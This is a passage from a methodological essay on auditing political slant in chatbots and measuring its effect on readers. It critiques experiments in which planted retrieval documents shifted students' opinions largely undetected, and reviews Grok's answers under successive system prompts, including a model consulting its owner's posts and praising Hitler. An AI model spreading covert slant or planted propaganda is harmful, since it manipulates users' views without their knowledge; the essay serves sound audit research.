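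The gap between the parties can distort a measured shift if the mix of readers changes. Suppose Republicans rate a set of answers at −0.4, on a scale where negative numbers mean left, and Democrats rate the same answers at −0.1. With equal numbers of each, the average is −0.25. If 70% of the readers are Democrats, it is −0.19. A study that used the evenly split group for the baseline condition and the mostly Democratic group for the altered condition would find a shift of 0.06 to the right, even if the answers hadn't changed. Assigning readers to the conditions at random prevents this, as does weighting both groups to the same mix of parties.

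The number of ratings also makes the study look more precise than it is. The 24 models received an average of at least 7,500 ratings each, but the ratings aren't independent, because each person gave 18 of them and they all concern the same 30 topics. If each rating were an independent choice between left and right, a split of 51.2% to 48.8% would be statistically significant. Even with standard errors that account for the dependence, a slant that no ordinary user would notice can be statistically significant in a sample this large.

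Comparing answers side by side probably also makes participants more sensitive to slant. A one-sided answer looks more one-sided next to a balanced one, but chatbot users normally see only one answer.

### A change of instructions that readers noticed

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a condition in which they told the models to take a neutral stance. Participants found these answers less slanted and better in quality, and were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived left-leaning bias fell most among Republicans.

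The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. This may mean that the models presented the arguments more fairly, or just that they hedged more. A developer could make an answer seem less slanted by adding cautious phrases, even if its reasons still favour one side. Checking the balance of reasons in the same answers would help to show whether they were fairer or only more cautious.

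Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers without a slant, even when the alternative leaned their own way. This is evidence against the idea that people want a chatbot to repeat their politics. But people who dislike an answer for some other reason may be more likely to call it slanted, which would produce part of the same pattern. The instruction to be neutral gives better evidence because the researchers used it to change the answers.

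Perceived slant also has little to do with accuracy. Hall told Harrison that users may see a wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. The study mostly avoided this problem by asking about conflicts between values.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall says that models' ratings of political bias frequently diverge from those of Americans who read the same text. Using a language model to predict how readers will see an answer may therefore mislead, though it would be much cheaper than surveying them. Hall is criticizing the tests by Anthropic and OpenAI described earlier, in which the companies use their own models as graders. A grader may still be consistent enough to track a shift in some feature of the answers, but that wouldn't show whether readers would notice the shift.

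### What the students in three attack studies thought afterwards

The papers on planted documents also measured readers' opinions. In each one, students used a question-answering system whose documents the researchers had either manipulated or left unchanged, and gave their opinions on a seven-point scale. Such a scale has six steps from end to end, so one step is about 17% of the range.

In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong and colleagues had 27 college students use the clean system and 27 use the manipulated one, for three rounds of questions on each of two topics. The students didn't know the study's purpose and gave their opinions only at the end. *FlippedRAG*, by Chen and colleagues, also had two groups of 27 and took ratings only at the end, but covered three topics. The first two rows of the table come from *Topic-FlipRAG*, with scores converted from a scale of 0 to 1, and the other three come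 from *FlippedRAG*. Higher numbers mean more support.

| Topic | Target | Clean system | Manipulated system | Difference in steps | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming vegetarian | Support | 3.70 | 4.66 | +0.96 | 16% |
| Colonising space | Opposition | 5.56 | 4.54 | −1.02 | 17% |
| Genetically modified organisms | Support | 4.88 | 5.55 | +0.67 | 11% |
| Corporate income tax | Opposition | 3.59 | 2.70 | −0.89 | 15% |
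| Medical aid in dying | Opposition | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 | 34% |

Gong and colleagues describe their result as polarity shifts of more than 16%. This percentage is the difference between two groups' average opinions as a share of the scale's range, not the share of students who changed their minds. The study didn't measure how any student's opinion changed, because students gave no rating beforehand. On space colonisation, the students who used the manipulated system still supported it on average, though less strongly. The researchers give no significance test alongside these averages.

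*FlippedRAG*'s headline figure for opinion change, about 20%, is presumably the average of its three differences, which is 1.20 steps or 20% of the range. Much of that comes from medical aid in dying, and the other two topics average 13%. Chen and colleagues compared the groups with t-tests, and all three p-values were below 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, are about 0.04 to 1.30 steps for genetically modified organisms, 0.22 to 1.56 for corporate tax and 1.08 to 3.00 for medical aid in dying. All three results would also remain significant after Holm's correction, but the effects for the first two topics could be quite small.

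Without earlier ratings, these comparisons depend on the groups having held similar opinions at the start. Random assignment would make large differences unlikely, and the t-test accounts for the chance differences that remain. But neither paper explains how the researchers split the participants into groups. If friends or classmates ended up in the same group, for example, the groups' opinions might have differed before anyone used the system.

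### Ratings before and after in DiscourseFlip

Gong and colleagues improved on this design in *DiscourseFlip*. They randomly assigned 81 students to three groups. Two of the groups rated their opinions before and after four rounds of questions on each of two topics, Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. Group A used the clean system and group B the manipulated one. Group C also used the manipulated system, but its task was to judge whether someone had manipulated the answers.

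In group B, 51.85% of the students moved towards the target. The paper reports average shifts of 22.57% for Biden and 23.72% for James, and gives 24% in its summary. The percentages are consistent with groups of 27, in which case the group B figure would be 14 students, and the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 34% to 69%.

It isn't clear whether the average shifts cover all 27 students or only the 14 who moved towards the target. If they cover all 27, the group moved by about 1.4 steps on average, and the 14 must have moved by at least 2.6 steps on average. If they cover only the 14, those students typically moved by one or two steps, and the average for the whole group was at most about 0.7 steps, or 12% of the range. The second reading fits the figures better. An average over 27 people on this scale should be a multiple of 1/162 of the range, and neither figure is close to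 such a multiple. Both are within 0.1 percentage points of a multiple of 1/84, as expected for an average over 14 people. The small mismatches could come from rounding the individual scores.

Group A shows how much opinions move when nobody has manipulated the system, so it plays the same role as the noise floor for answers. Gong and colleagues write that group A's opinions remained largely stable, apart from natural variation between topics. The manipulation's effect should be estimated as the average change in group B minus the average change in group A, with a confidence interval. The share of students who moved needs the same comparison, because people often give slightly different ratings when asked twice. If a sixth of group A also moved in the target direction, the manipulation would account for the movement of only about a third of group B.

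### Whether readers noticed

*DiscourseFlip* reports in its summary that over 85% of participants saw no manipulation or got its target wrong. This figure is an average over two topics, and it combines two quite different groups. For Biden, about a quarter of group C thought the answers were normal, slightly more than half suspected manipulation but named the wrong target, and 22% named the right one. For James, the shares were 52%, 41% and 7%. So about 74% suspected manipulation in the answers about Biden, and 48% in those about James.

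The students often missed the target but still distrusted the answers. The task itself may have made them suspicious, since asking people to look for manipulation encourages them to find some. To measure this effect, the study would have needed a fourth group that looked for manipulation in the clean system. If half of that group had also been suspicious, we could infer little about the manipulated answers from group C's suspicion.

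Asking different people about manipulation and about their own opinions was sensible, because the first question could easily affect answers to the second. But nobody knows whether the students in group B who changed their opinions had noticed a slant, so the study can't show whether noticing one protects a reader from it.

### Why the effects may be smaller outside the laboratory

With 27 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.4 steps, which is typical of the *FlippedRAG* ratings, a comparison has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.07 steps. Four of the five differences in the table are smaller than that. In studies of this size, real effects often fail to reach significance, and those that do tend to be overestimated. If the true difference were half a step, for example, only an estimate above about 0.77 steps would reach significance.

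The choice of topics adds more uncertainty. The three papers cover seven topics between them, all chosen by the researchers, and *FlippedRAG*'s results alone range from 11% to 34% of the scale. Adding students would make the estimate for each topic more precise, but it would not show how opinions move on other topics. The three research teams also overlap, so similar results aren't fully independent confirmation. College students may also react differently from older people, who have often had longer to form an opinion.

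The students gave all their ratings right after using the system, when the arguments they had read were still easy to recall. The influence of those arguments may fade within days, but measuring this raises an ethical problem. Chen and colleagues rightly told participants about the manipulation as soon as the experiment ended, so any later rating would include the effect of that explanation. A follow-up would have to come before the explanation, which would leave people with manipulated views for longer. That would be easier to justify with less sensitive topics.

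Another problem is *demand effects*, where participants guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Someone who rates LeBron James, reads four critical answers about him and then rates him again can probably guess that the study is about opinion change. A control group that reads balanced answers only partly solves this, because only the manipulated answers hint at the expected direction. Researchers can hide the important question among unrelated ones, ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, or look at a decision with real consequences instead of a rating.

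### Experiments with biased chatbots

The students could ask a few questions about topics the researchers had selected. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who identified as Democrats or Republicans had longer discussions with a chatbot about US political topics and then made decisions about them. The paper concludes that biased models can influence such decisions.

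Recording party membership makes it possible to compare Democrats with Republicans, which the student experiments don't do. A liberal model that moved only Democrats would mostly be strengthening views they already held, while one that also moved Republicans could change the balance of opinion. The average shift across all participants might be the same in both cases. A decision is also a more demanding measure than a rating, because someone can move one step on a scale and still make the same choice.

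*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises another experiment, by Potter and colleagues (2024), in which supporters of Donald Trump leaned more towards Joe Biden after debating with a language model. Potter and colleagues also found that models favoured Biden's policies in the length and tone of their answers and in what they refused to discuss. A stance label could easily miss some of these differences. A debate may soften people's views whichever side the model takes, so to isolate the effect of the model's lean, researchers would need to compare these participants with people who debated a balanced model.

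Putting these results on a common scale with the student experiments would require more assumptions than the data support. A shift in support for a presidential candidate and a shift in opinion on corporate tax are different outcomes, and a debate is a stronger treatment than three or four answers. Together, the results make it likely that slanted answers can move opinions in the direction of the slant, but how much they do so in ordinary use is uncertain. Hall writes that it isn't yet clear whether language models will affect policy attitudes more or less than other media do.

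### The smallest shift that matters

The margin for an equivalence test could come from research on readers. It could be the smallest shift in an answer that readers notice, or the smallest shift that changes their opinions enough to matter. The first may be more relevant to a developer worried about trust, but it could be the wrong choice for someone worried about covert influence, because a shift that nobody notices may still persuade.

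The student experiments aren't enough to set the second margin, because they could reliably detect only large differences and tested manipulations designed to have a strong effect. They give some evidence that a large shift in answers can matter, but they don't show how small a shift must be to be negligible.

A small average change in opinion can matter if it affects many people. Suppose opinions on a ballot measure follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.4 steps, centred on the midpoint of the scale. Moving everyone by 0.1 steps, less than 2% of the range, would raise the share of supporters from 50% to about 53%, which could change the result of a close vote. If 90% of people already supported the measure, the same movement would add only about one percentage point. Whether a change in opinion matters therefore depends on the issue and on how many people use the system.

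Detecting such a change takes a much larger study. With one rating per person, an experiment would need about 3,100 people per group to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.1 steps. If it also recorded opinions beforehand, and the earlier and later ratings had a 0.8 correlation, about 1,100 per group would be enough. Earlier ratings help for much the same reason that pairing answers by question does.

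### Estimating a curve from answer shift to opinion shift

To find the smallest shift that matters, researchers would have to vary the size of the shift. They could prepare several versions of the answers to each question, with signed shifts of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 on the stance scale from 0 to 2. (A shift of half a step could mean that half of the answers a person reads have moved by one step.) Length, tone and factual accuracy should stay as similar as possible. Each participant would give an opinion, read one randomly chosen version and give an opinion again. The model for the second rating is

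$$O_{\text{after}}=a+f(x)+c\,O_{\text{before}}+u+e,$$

where $x$ is the signed shift of the answers the person read, $u$ is a difference between topics, $e$ is the remaining variation between people, and $f$ is the curve, with $f(0)=0$.

Random assignment, with all five versions used for every topic, separates the effect of an answer's slant from the effect of the evidence on its topic. It would take less work to score existing answers and check whether people who read more slanted ones changed their opinions more. But models may give slanted answers mainly on topics where the evidence is one-sided, and readers might then be responding to the evidence.

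If $f$ is a straight line with slope $\beta$, the smallest shift that matters is

$$x^*=\frac{m}{\beta},$$

where $m$ is the smallest change of opinion worth caring about. Suppose opinions move by 0.2 steps for each step of stance, and $m$ is 0.1 steps. Then $x^*$ is 0.5, and a shift of half a step in the answers is the smallest that matters. With the same variation between people as before, about 1,600 participants would estimate the slope to within 0.06 either way, which puts $x^*$ between about 0.4 and 0.7. To be cautious, a study of answers could use the lower end as its margin. This calculation assumes that the slope is the same for every topic. If it isn't, the uncertainty will be greater, and more topics will help more than more participants.

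The curve may not be straight. Small shifts might have no effect until enough of the answer favors one side, or large ones might make readers suspicious, flattening or even reversing the curve. Five versions are enough to detect patterns like these. A separate group of readers could rate the same versions for perceived slant, which would show whether the curve bends where people begin to notice the slant. Researchers could also run the test suggested in the previous section by adding versions that differ only in framing.

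None of the experiments described here has estimated such a curve. Each of the three attack papers compares one manipulated system with a clean one. This gives two points, which a straight line, a threshold or a flattening curve could all fit. The study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall covered a wide range of answers, but measured what readers thought of the answers, not whether their opinions on the issues changed.

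Dividing the published shifts in readers' opinions by the published shifts in answers gives odd results. In *FlippedRAG*, the answers moved by about 25% of their scale and the students by 20% of theirs, a ratio of 0.8. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, the adjusted shift in answers is about 12.5% of the scale and the students moved by about 16.5%, which would mean that the readers moved further than the answers did. The figures for answers are averages over many topics, while each student read several answers on two or three topics that the researchers had picked. To calculate even one point on the curve, a study would have to report the stance of the answers its participants read.

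## Before-and-after studies of deployed chatbots

In the student experiments, the researchers ran both the clean system and the manipulated one. An outside auditor who suspects that a commercial chatbot's answers have shifted can observe the answers but usually can't rerun the old version. The company may have changed the chatbot without telling anyone, and the old version may no longer exist. The auditor therefore needs a different baseline.

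### Substitutes for the untouched system

The simplest substitute baseline is the same chatbot's answers from an earlier date, but any difference then reflects everything that changed in between, including the news. If the developer still offers an earlier version of the model, researchers can question both versions on the same day. This removes the effect of the news but still combines the effects of all the changes between the two versions. A third option is the developer interface (API), which gives programmers access to the model without the public chatbot's system prompt, though it may also lack the chatbot's search tools and memory. A fourth is another company's chatbot, but that comparison alone shows only that the two systems differ, not that either has shifted.

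Outsiders can sometimes still run an experiment. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes the system prompt as a practical, low-effort way for a company to give a model an ideological lean. The system prompt is also the easiest part of a chatbot for outsiders to test, if the company publishes it.

### Grok's answers under successive system prompts

xAI has published system prompts for Grok, and the *New York Times* used past ones in an analysis from September 2025, "How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image". According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They put them to Grok through its API, adding the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They asked the questions repeatedly, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative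 following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, and WBUR (2025) puts the total at thousands of answers. With five prompts, for example, 2,000 answers would be about ten per question and prompt.

The dates of the prompts make it possible to place each change within a few days.

| 2025 | Change by xAI | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Version in use at the time | Declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
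| July 6 | Told Grok to be "politically incorrect" | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| Early July | Rolled back the prompt after Grok praised Hitler | Moved significantly to the left |
| July 11 | Told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Further right than before on more than half of the questions |
| July 15 | Restored a prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | Not given |

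By July 11, Grok's answers had shifted right most on government and the economy. Its answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

The Decoder gives no scoring rule or margin of error, and "more than half", meaning at least 21 of the 41 questions, is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers moved left. If 21 answers moved right and the other 20 stayed where they were, this is overwhelming evidence of a shift to the right, but if the other 20 moved left, it is no evidence of one. The average signed shift would show the size of any overall shift.

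The measured shift also depends on the starting date. Grok's answer to how many genders there are was "potentially infinite" on July 8 and only two by July 11. The July 8 answer may have come from the rolled-back version, which had just moved to the left. If so, part of the change was a return to an earlier position, and a comparison with May would give a smaller shift.

Knowing when a prompt was in use also doesn't show which line in it had the effect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on July 8 that Grok's instructions told it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, so the July 11 prompt was not the first with an instruction of this kind. To find out which line mattered, a researcher would have to add and remove the lines one at a time.

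Asking all 41 questions under each prompt was better than relying on examples that users had noticed. People share those examples because the answer changed, so a collection of them can't show how often answers changed. In one example reported by WBUR, Grok first named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the new answer was "low fertility rates".

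If the reporters ran every prompt on the same model, only the prompts or chance can explain the differences. The comparison recreates what users saw only if xAI hadn't also replaced the model between May and July. Rerunning the prompts might also miss things the public chatbot could do. According to AI News' *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions*, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions, although they hadn't asked it to. They suspected fine-tuning or hidden instructions. A test without access to those posts would not have detected this behaviour, which a revised prompt seems to have ended.

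The *Times* also had a baseline with no such instructions, a version called "Unprompted Grok" that xAI sells to businesses. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Together with the dated changes, this is good evidence that the system prompts caused most of the public version's slant.

### Later audits of Grok

Later tests of Grok use other questions and scales, so their results can't be added to the *Times* series. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). The other seven models scored between 19 and 39. The paper gives Grok's score as −22.7 in one place and its mean as −7.81 in another. The mean has a standard deviation of 30.83, so its 95% confidence interval is about −22 to +7. Grok was clearly less liberal than the others on this test,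 but it may not have leaned conservative.

These scores vary too much to be a good baseline for a before-and-after study. If someone ran 20 different scenarios on a later Grok and the scores varied as much, the true shift would have to be about 27 points for an 80% chance of detecting it. Reusing the same scenarios would probably make smaller shifts much easier to detect, because each scenario's new score could be compared with its old one.

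The language of the question can also affect the answer. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found that Grok 4.6 called Marine Le Pen's party pro-Russian when asked in Ukrainian but rejected the label when asked in French. The answers in both languages acknowledged the party's ties to Russia, but the French ones used a narrower meaning of "pro-Russian". An auditor who asked in one language in May and the other in July could easily mistake this difference for a change in the model's stance over time.

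### From one GPT version to the next

The best-known comparison of versions is *"Turning right"?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and resampled the results to estimate their uncertainty (bootstrapping). They ran more than 3,000 tests in all, although Euronews (2025) reports more than 3,000 for each model.

The newer versions had moved to the right but remained in the libertarian-left quarter of the map. According to Gizmodo's summary, the shift was statistically significant on both economic and social issues.

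As with the 200,000 personas of Bernardelle and colleagues, running a test thousands of times can make even a small shift statistically significant without adding any new statements to the test. If the shift comes from two changed answers, repeating the test will measure it precisely, but it will still cover only those two statements.

Versions can also differ in how they respond to instructions. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) ran the same questionnaire 100 times on each model, and both scored in the libertarian-left quadrant when given no role. When the prompt assigned a right-wing libertarian role, GPT-3.5's answers fell in a different quadrant from the one assigned. If a company keeps its system prompt but replaces the model behind it, the prompt may therefore shift the answers by a different amount.

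A study that compares each release with the one before it has a drifting baseline, so it can miss a gradual shift. Suppose three new versions each move 0.10 points further in the same direction, and the study can reliably detect only shifts of 0.14 or more. It may never detect a change, although the total is 0.30. The solution is to keep one early version and compare every later one with it.

This only works while the early version is available, so an auditor should also save the full text of that version's answers. The saved text won't cover questions added later, but it allows a new judge to score the old and new answers together. If each set were scored by a different judge, a difference between the judges could be mistaken for a shift in the chatbot.

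### The Demos audit and its missing baseline

Some audits of deployed models measure how often answers take a particular side, without measuring whether that has changed. A prominent example comes from the British think tank Demos. In 2026, Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, examined how AI models handled material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. This organisation presents itself as a human rights group, but the late head of the Wagner Group, Yevgeny Prigozhin, founded it, and both the US and the EU have sanctioned it. ("GEO" stands for generative engine optimisation, the business of making content more likely to appear in AI answers.)

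*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes how the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles. They wrote prompts about the claims in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. They collected 3,000 answers, or four for each combination of claim, language and model if they were evenly spread.

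All five models sometimes cited the foundation favourably. About 500 answers (16.6%) endorsed the claims or repeated them uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Leaving out the sanctions is weak evidence of stance, so adding the 30.9% to the 16.6% would exaggerate how many answers took the foundation's side.

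Neither Nilsson-Julien's article nor lead author Carl Miller's (2026) summary in *AI Manipulation* describes a baseline. Asking the same questions with the foundation's sites blocked, or with web search turned off, would provide a suitable one. Without it, the 16.6% figure is only a level and can't show how far the answers shifted.

The baseline may not be close to zero, even though some of the claims are bizarre, such as the claim that Ukraine processes the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. A model may go along with a leading question whatever it finds online. It may also have learned such claims in training, an objection that flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile but partly persuasive blog post, raises. The answers cited 437 different links to the foundation's content, which suggests that search played some part but doesn't show that the retrieved pages changed the stance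 of the answers.

Some evidence suggests that memory is a plausible alternative explanation. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found articles from the pro-Russian Pravda network and other state-linked sources in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It also found that a large open model could reproduce some of this material almost word for word. The Demos study involved a different publisher, so these findings show only that memory is a possible explanation.

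The blog's other statistical argument is weaker. It notes that the company NewsGuard also got 16.6% in a 2025 test of false claims about Australian elections, and suggests that the test design may be at fault. But two studies with different questions can easily get the same percentage by coincidence.

OpenAI and Mistral objected instead to the choice of models. OpenAI said that the researchers had tested a model, since retired, that was available only through its API and not in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished the raw model in the study from its ready-made product. These objections don't invalidate the results for the models Demos tested, but they make it uncertain how often ordinary users would see such answers. Because the OpenAI model has been retired, nobody can now run the missing baseline on it.

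*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), which the Global Disinformation Index commissioned, comes closer to the experiment that the Demos study needed. It reports an October 2026 test that compared Claude Sonnet 5 with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, but for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other.

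This result is a weak reason not to treat citations as a measure of stance. The difference of nine percentage points has a margin of error of about 22 points if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so the list could still have had a substantial effect. If it had no effect, one possible explanation is that other websites carried the same claims.

The measured rates also depend heavily on the questions asked. The same GDI study found that Claude and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers each, but it had deliberately picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage, and it counted answers that repeated a claim with a caveat. In an earlier study by Alyukov and colleagues, 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to UTS (2025). In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025)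 found that almost a fifth of answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. These differences don't show that chatbots became more or less susceptible to disinformation over time.

Comparing a chatbot's level with that of the tools people would otherwise use also helps put it in context. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did this with 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian claims. Chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They left the claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The comparison helps people decide which tool to trust, but it doesn't measure how much the propaganda changed any tool's answers.

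### Subtracting the change in a comparison chatbot

A *difference-in-differences* analysis removes changes that would have happened anyway. It subtracts the change in something that the alteration shouldn't have affected:

$$\mathrm{DiD}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $A$ is the average score of the audited chatbot and $C$ that of a comparison chatbot.

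Suppose a company rewrites its chatbot's system prompt in June. In May and again in July, an auditor asks this chatbot and another one the same 100 questions about economic regulation and 100 contested questions about sport, which the new prompt doesn't mention. The scores are invented and run from −1 (opposing) to +1 (supporting).

| Chatbot and questions | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
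| Audited, regulation | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Comparison, regulation | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Audited, sport | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.05 |
| Comparison, sport | +0.18 | +0.16 | −0.02 |

The estimate for regulation is

$$-0.35-(-0.10)=-0.25.$$

If a financial scandal in June made both chatbots more critical of some proposals, the subtraction removes that effect. This assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the new prompt, the audited chatbot's average would have changed by the same amount as the comparison chatbot's. The two averages can start at different scores. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the prompt, but the auditor can check whether the two averages moved together in earlier months.

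Using the sport questions as the comparison instead gives −0.35 − (−0.05) = −0.30. This removes a change that affects all the chatbot's answers, such as a general tendency to disagree more, but it doesn't remove the effect of the scandal. It also fails if the alteration spreads to unrelated subjects, as the fine-tuning by Graham and colleagues did. Subtracting the difference-in-differences for sport (−0.03) from the one for regulation combines the two comparisons and gives −0.22.

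Each subtraction can add noise. If the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.5 for each chatbot and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the standard error of the estimate for regulation is

$$\frac{0.5\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\sqrt{100}}.$$

If the two changes are uncorrelated, the standard error of their difference is 0.071, compared with 0.05 for the audited chatbot's change alone, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.39 to −0.11. The comparison makes the estimate more precise only if the correlation is above 0.5. Below that, it may still be worth using because it removes a bias that asking more questions wouldn't remove.

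That interval reflects variation between questions but not between chatbots. The other company may have changed its own chatbot in June, in which case subtracting its shift would wrongly include part of that change in the estimate for the audited chatbot. Using several comparison chatbots helps. Suppose five of them moved by −0.12, −0.10, −0.06, −0.02 and +0.05. The audited chatbot's −0.35 is far outside this range. But if all six were equally likely to move the furthest, the audited one would do so by chance one time in six, so a ranking of only six chatbots can't be significant at the 5% level.

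The method gives a wrong estimate when the alteration also affects the comparison chatbot. Suppose both chatbots search the open web, and someone plants articles there that move the audited chatbot by −0.30 and the comparison by −0.20. The estimate is −0.10, a third of the true effect. If both had moved equally, the estimate would be zero, so the analysis could miss a shift shared by every chatbot that searches the web.

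When the change being studied is a new system prompt, it helps if the comparison chatbot searches the same web, because changes in search results then partly cancel out. When the change is planted articles, a better comparison is the same chatbot with the suspect sites excluded, or its answers to questions the articles don't address.

### Records that rule out other explanations

An auditor can rule out another cause of a shift only if they have the necessary information from both dates. Much of it can't be recovered later, so the auditor should record it starting with the first run.

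| Other explanation | What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Exact model version, published system prompt, date and time | Run the old version or prompt again on the same day as the new one |
| Search results | Search terms, links and the full text of retrieved pages | Turn search off, or give the model the saved pages |
| News events | When relevant events happened and when claims first appeared | Ask comparison chatbots the same questions on the same dates |
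| Location or language | Country of the connection, language of the question and settings | Repeat from a second location, with the same wording |
| Personalisation | Account, subscription, memory setting and earlier chats | Use new accounts with memory off on both dates |
| Chance | Every answer, including refusals, and any sampling settings | Run the baseline twice |

The last row is easy to neglect when the answers seem clear. In the GDI study, researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken control of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye. The answers fell into four categories, ranging from finding no evidence of this to presenting it as settled fact. If the categories were equally likely, two answers would differ in category 75% of the time even with no change in the system.

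Saving the links in an answer isn't enough to track search results. In that study, Claude searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to work out its sources from the text of its answers. Policy Genome found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of 98 matching answers in English. However, it notes that a saved result doesn't prove the model used it.

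A stronger test is to give the July model the pages saved in May directly. If it still gives its July answer, the search results probably didn't cause the change, but if it returns to the May answer, they probably did. The test requires a developer interface that lets the auditor supply the documents, and the results may not carry over exactly to the public product.

Fresh accounts avoid the effects of personalisation, but most real users have a history. To measure what those users see, an auditor can create several accounts with different histories and ask each the same questions on both dates. The shift is the average change within accounts. If only some accounts shift, the company may have changed how the chatbot adapts to its users, or it may have released the update to some users first. Repeating the test a week later can help distinguish between these explanations.

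Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* put all its questions to five AI services on one day, so the news was nearly the same for each service. Measuring a shift requires at least one more date, and preferably several before the suspected change. With only one date on each side, an auditor can't tell a sudden change from a gradual drift that had already begun.
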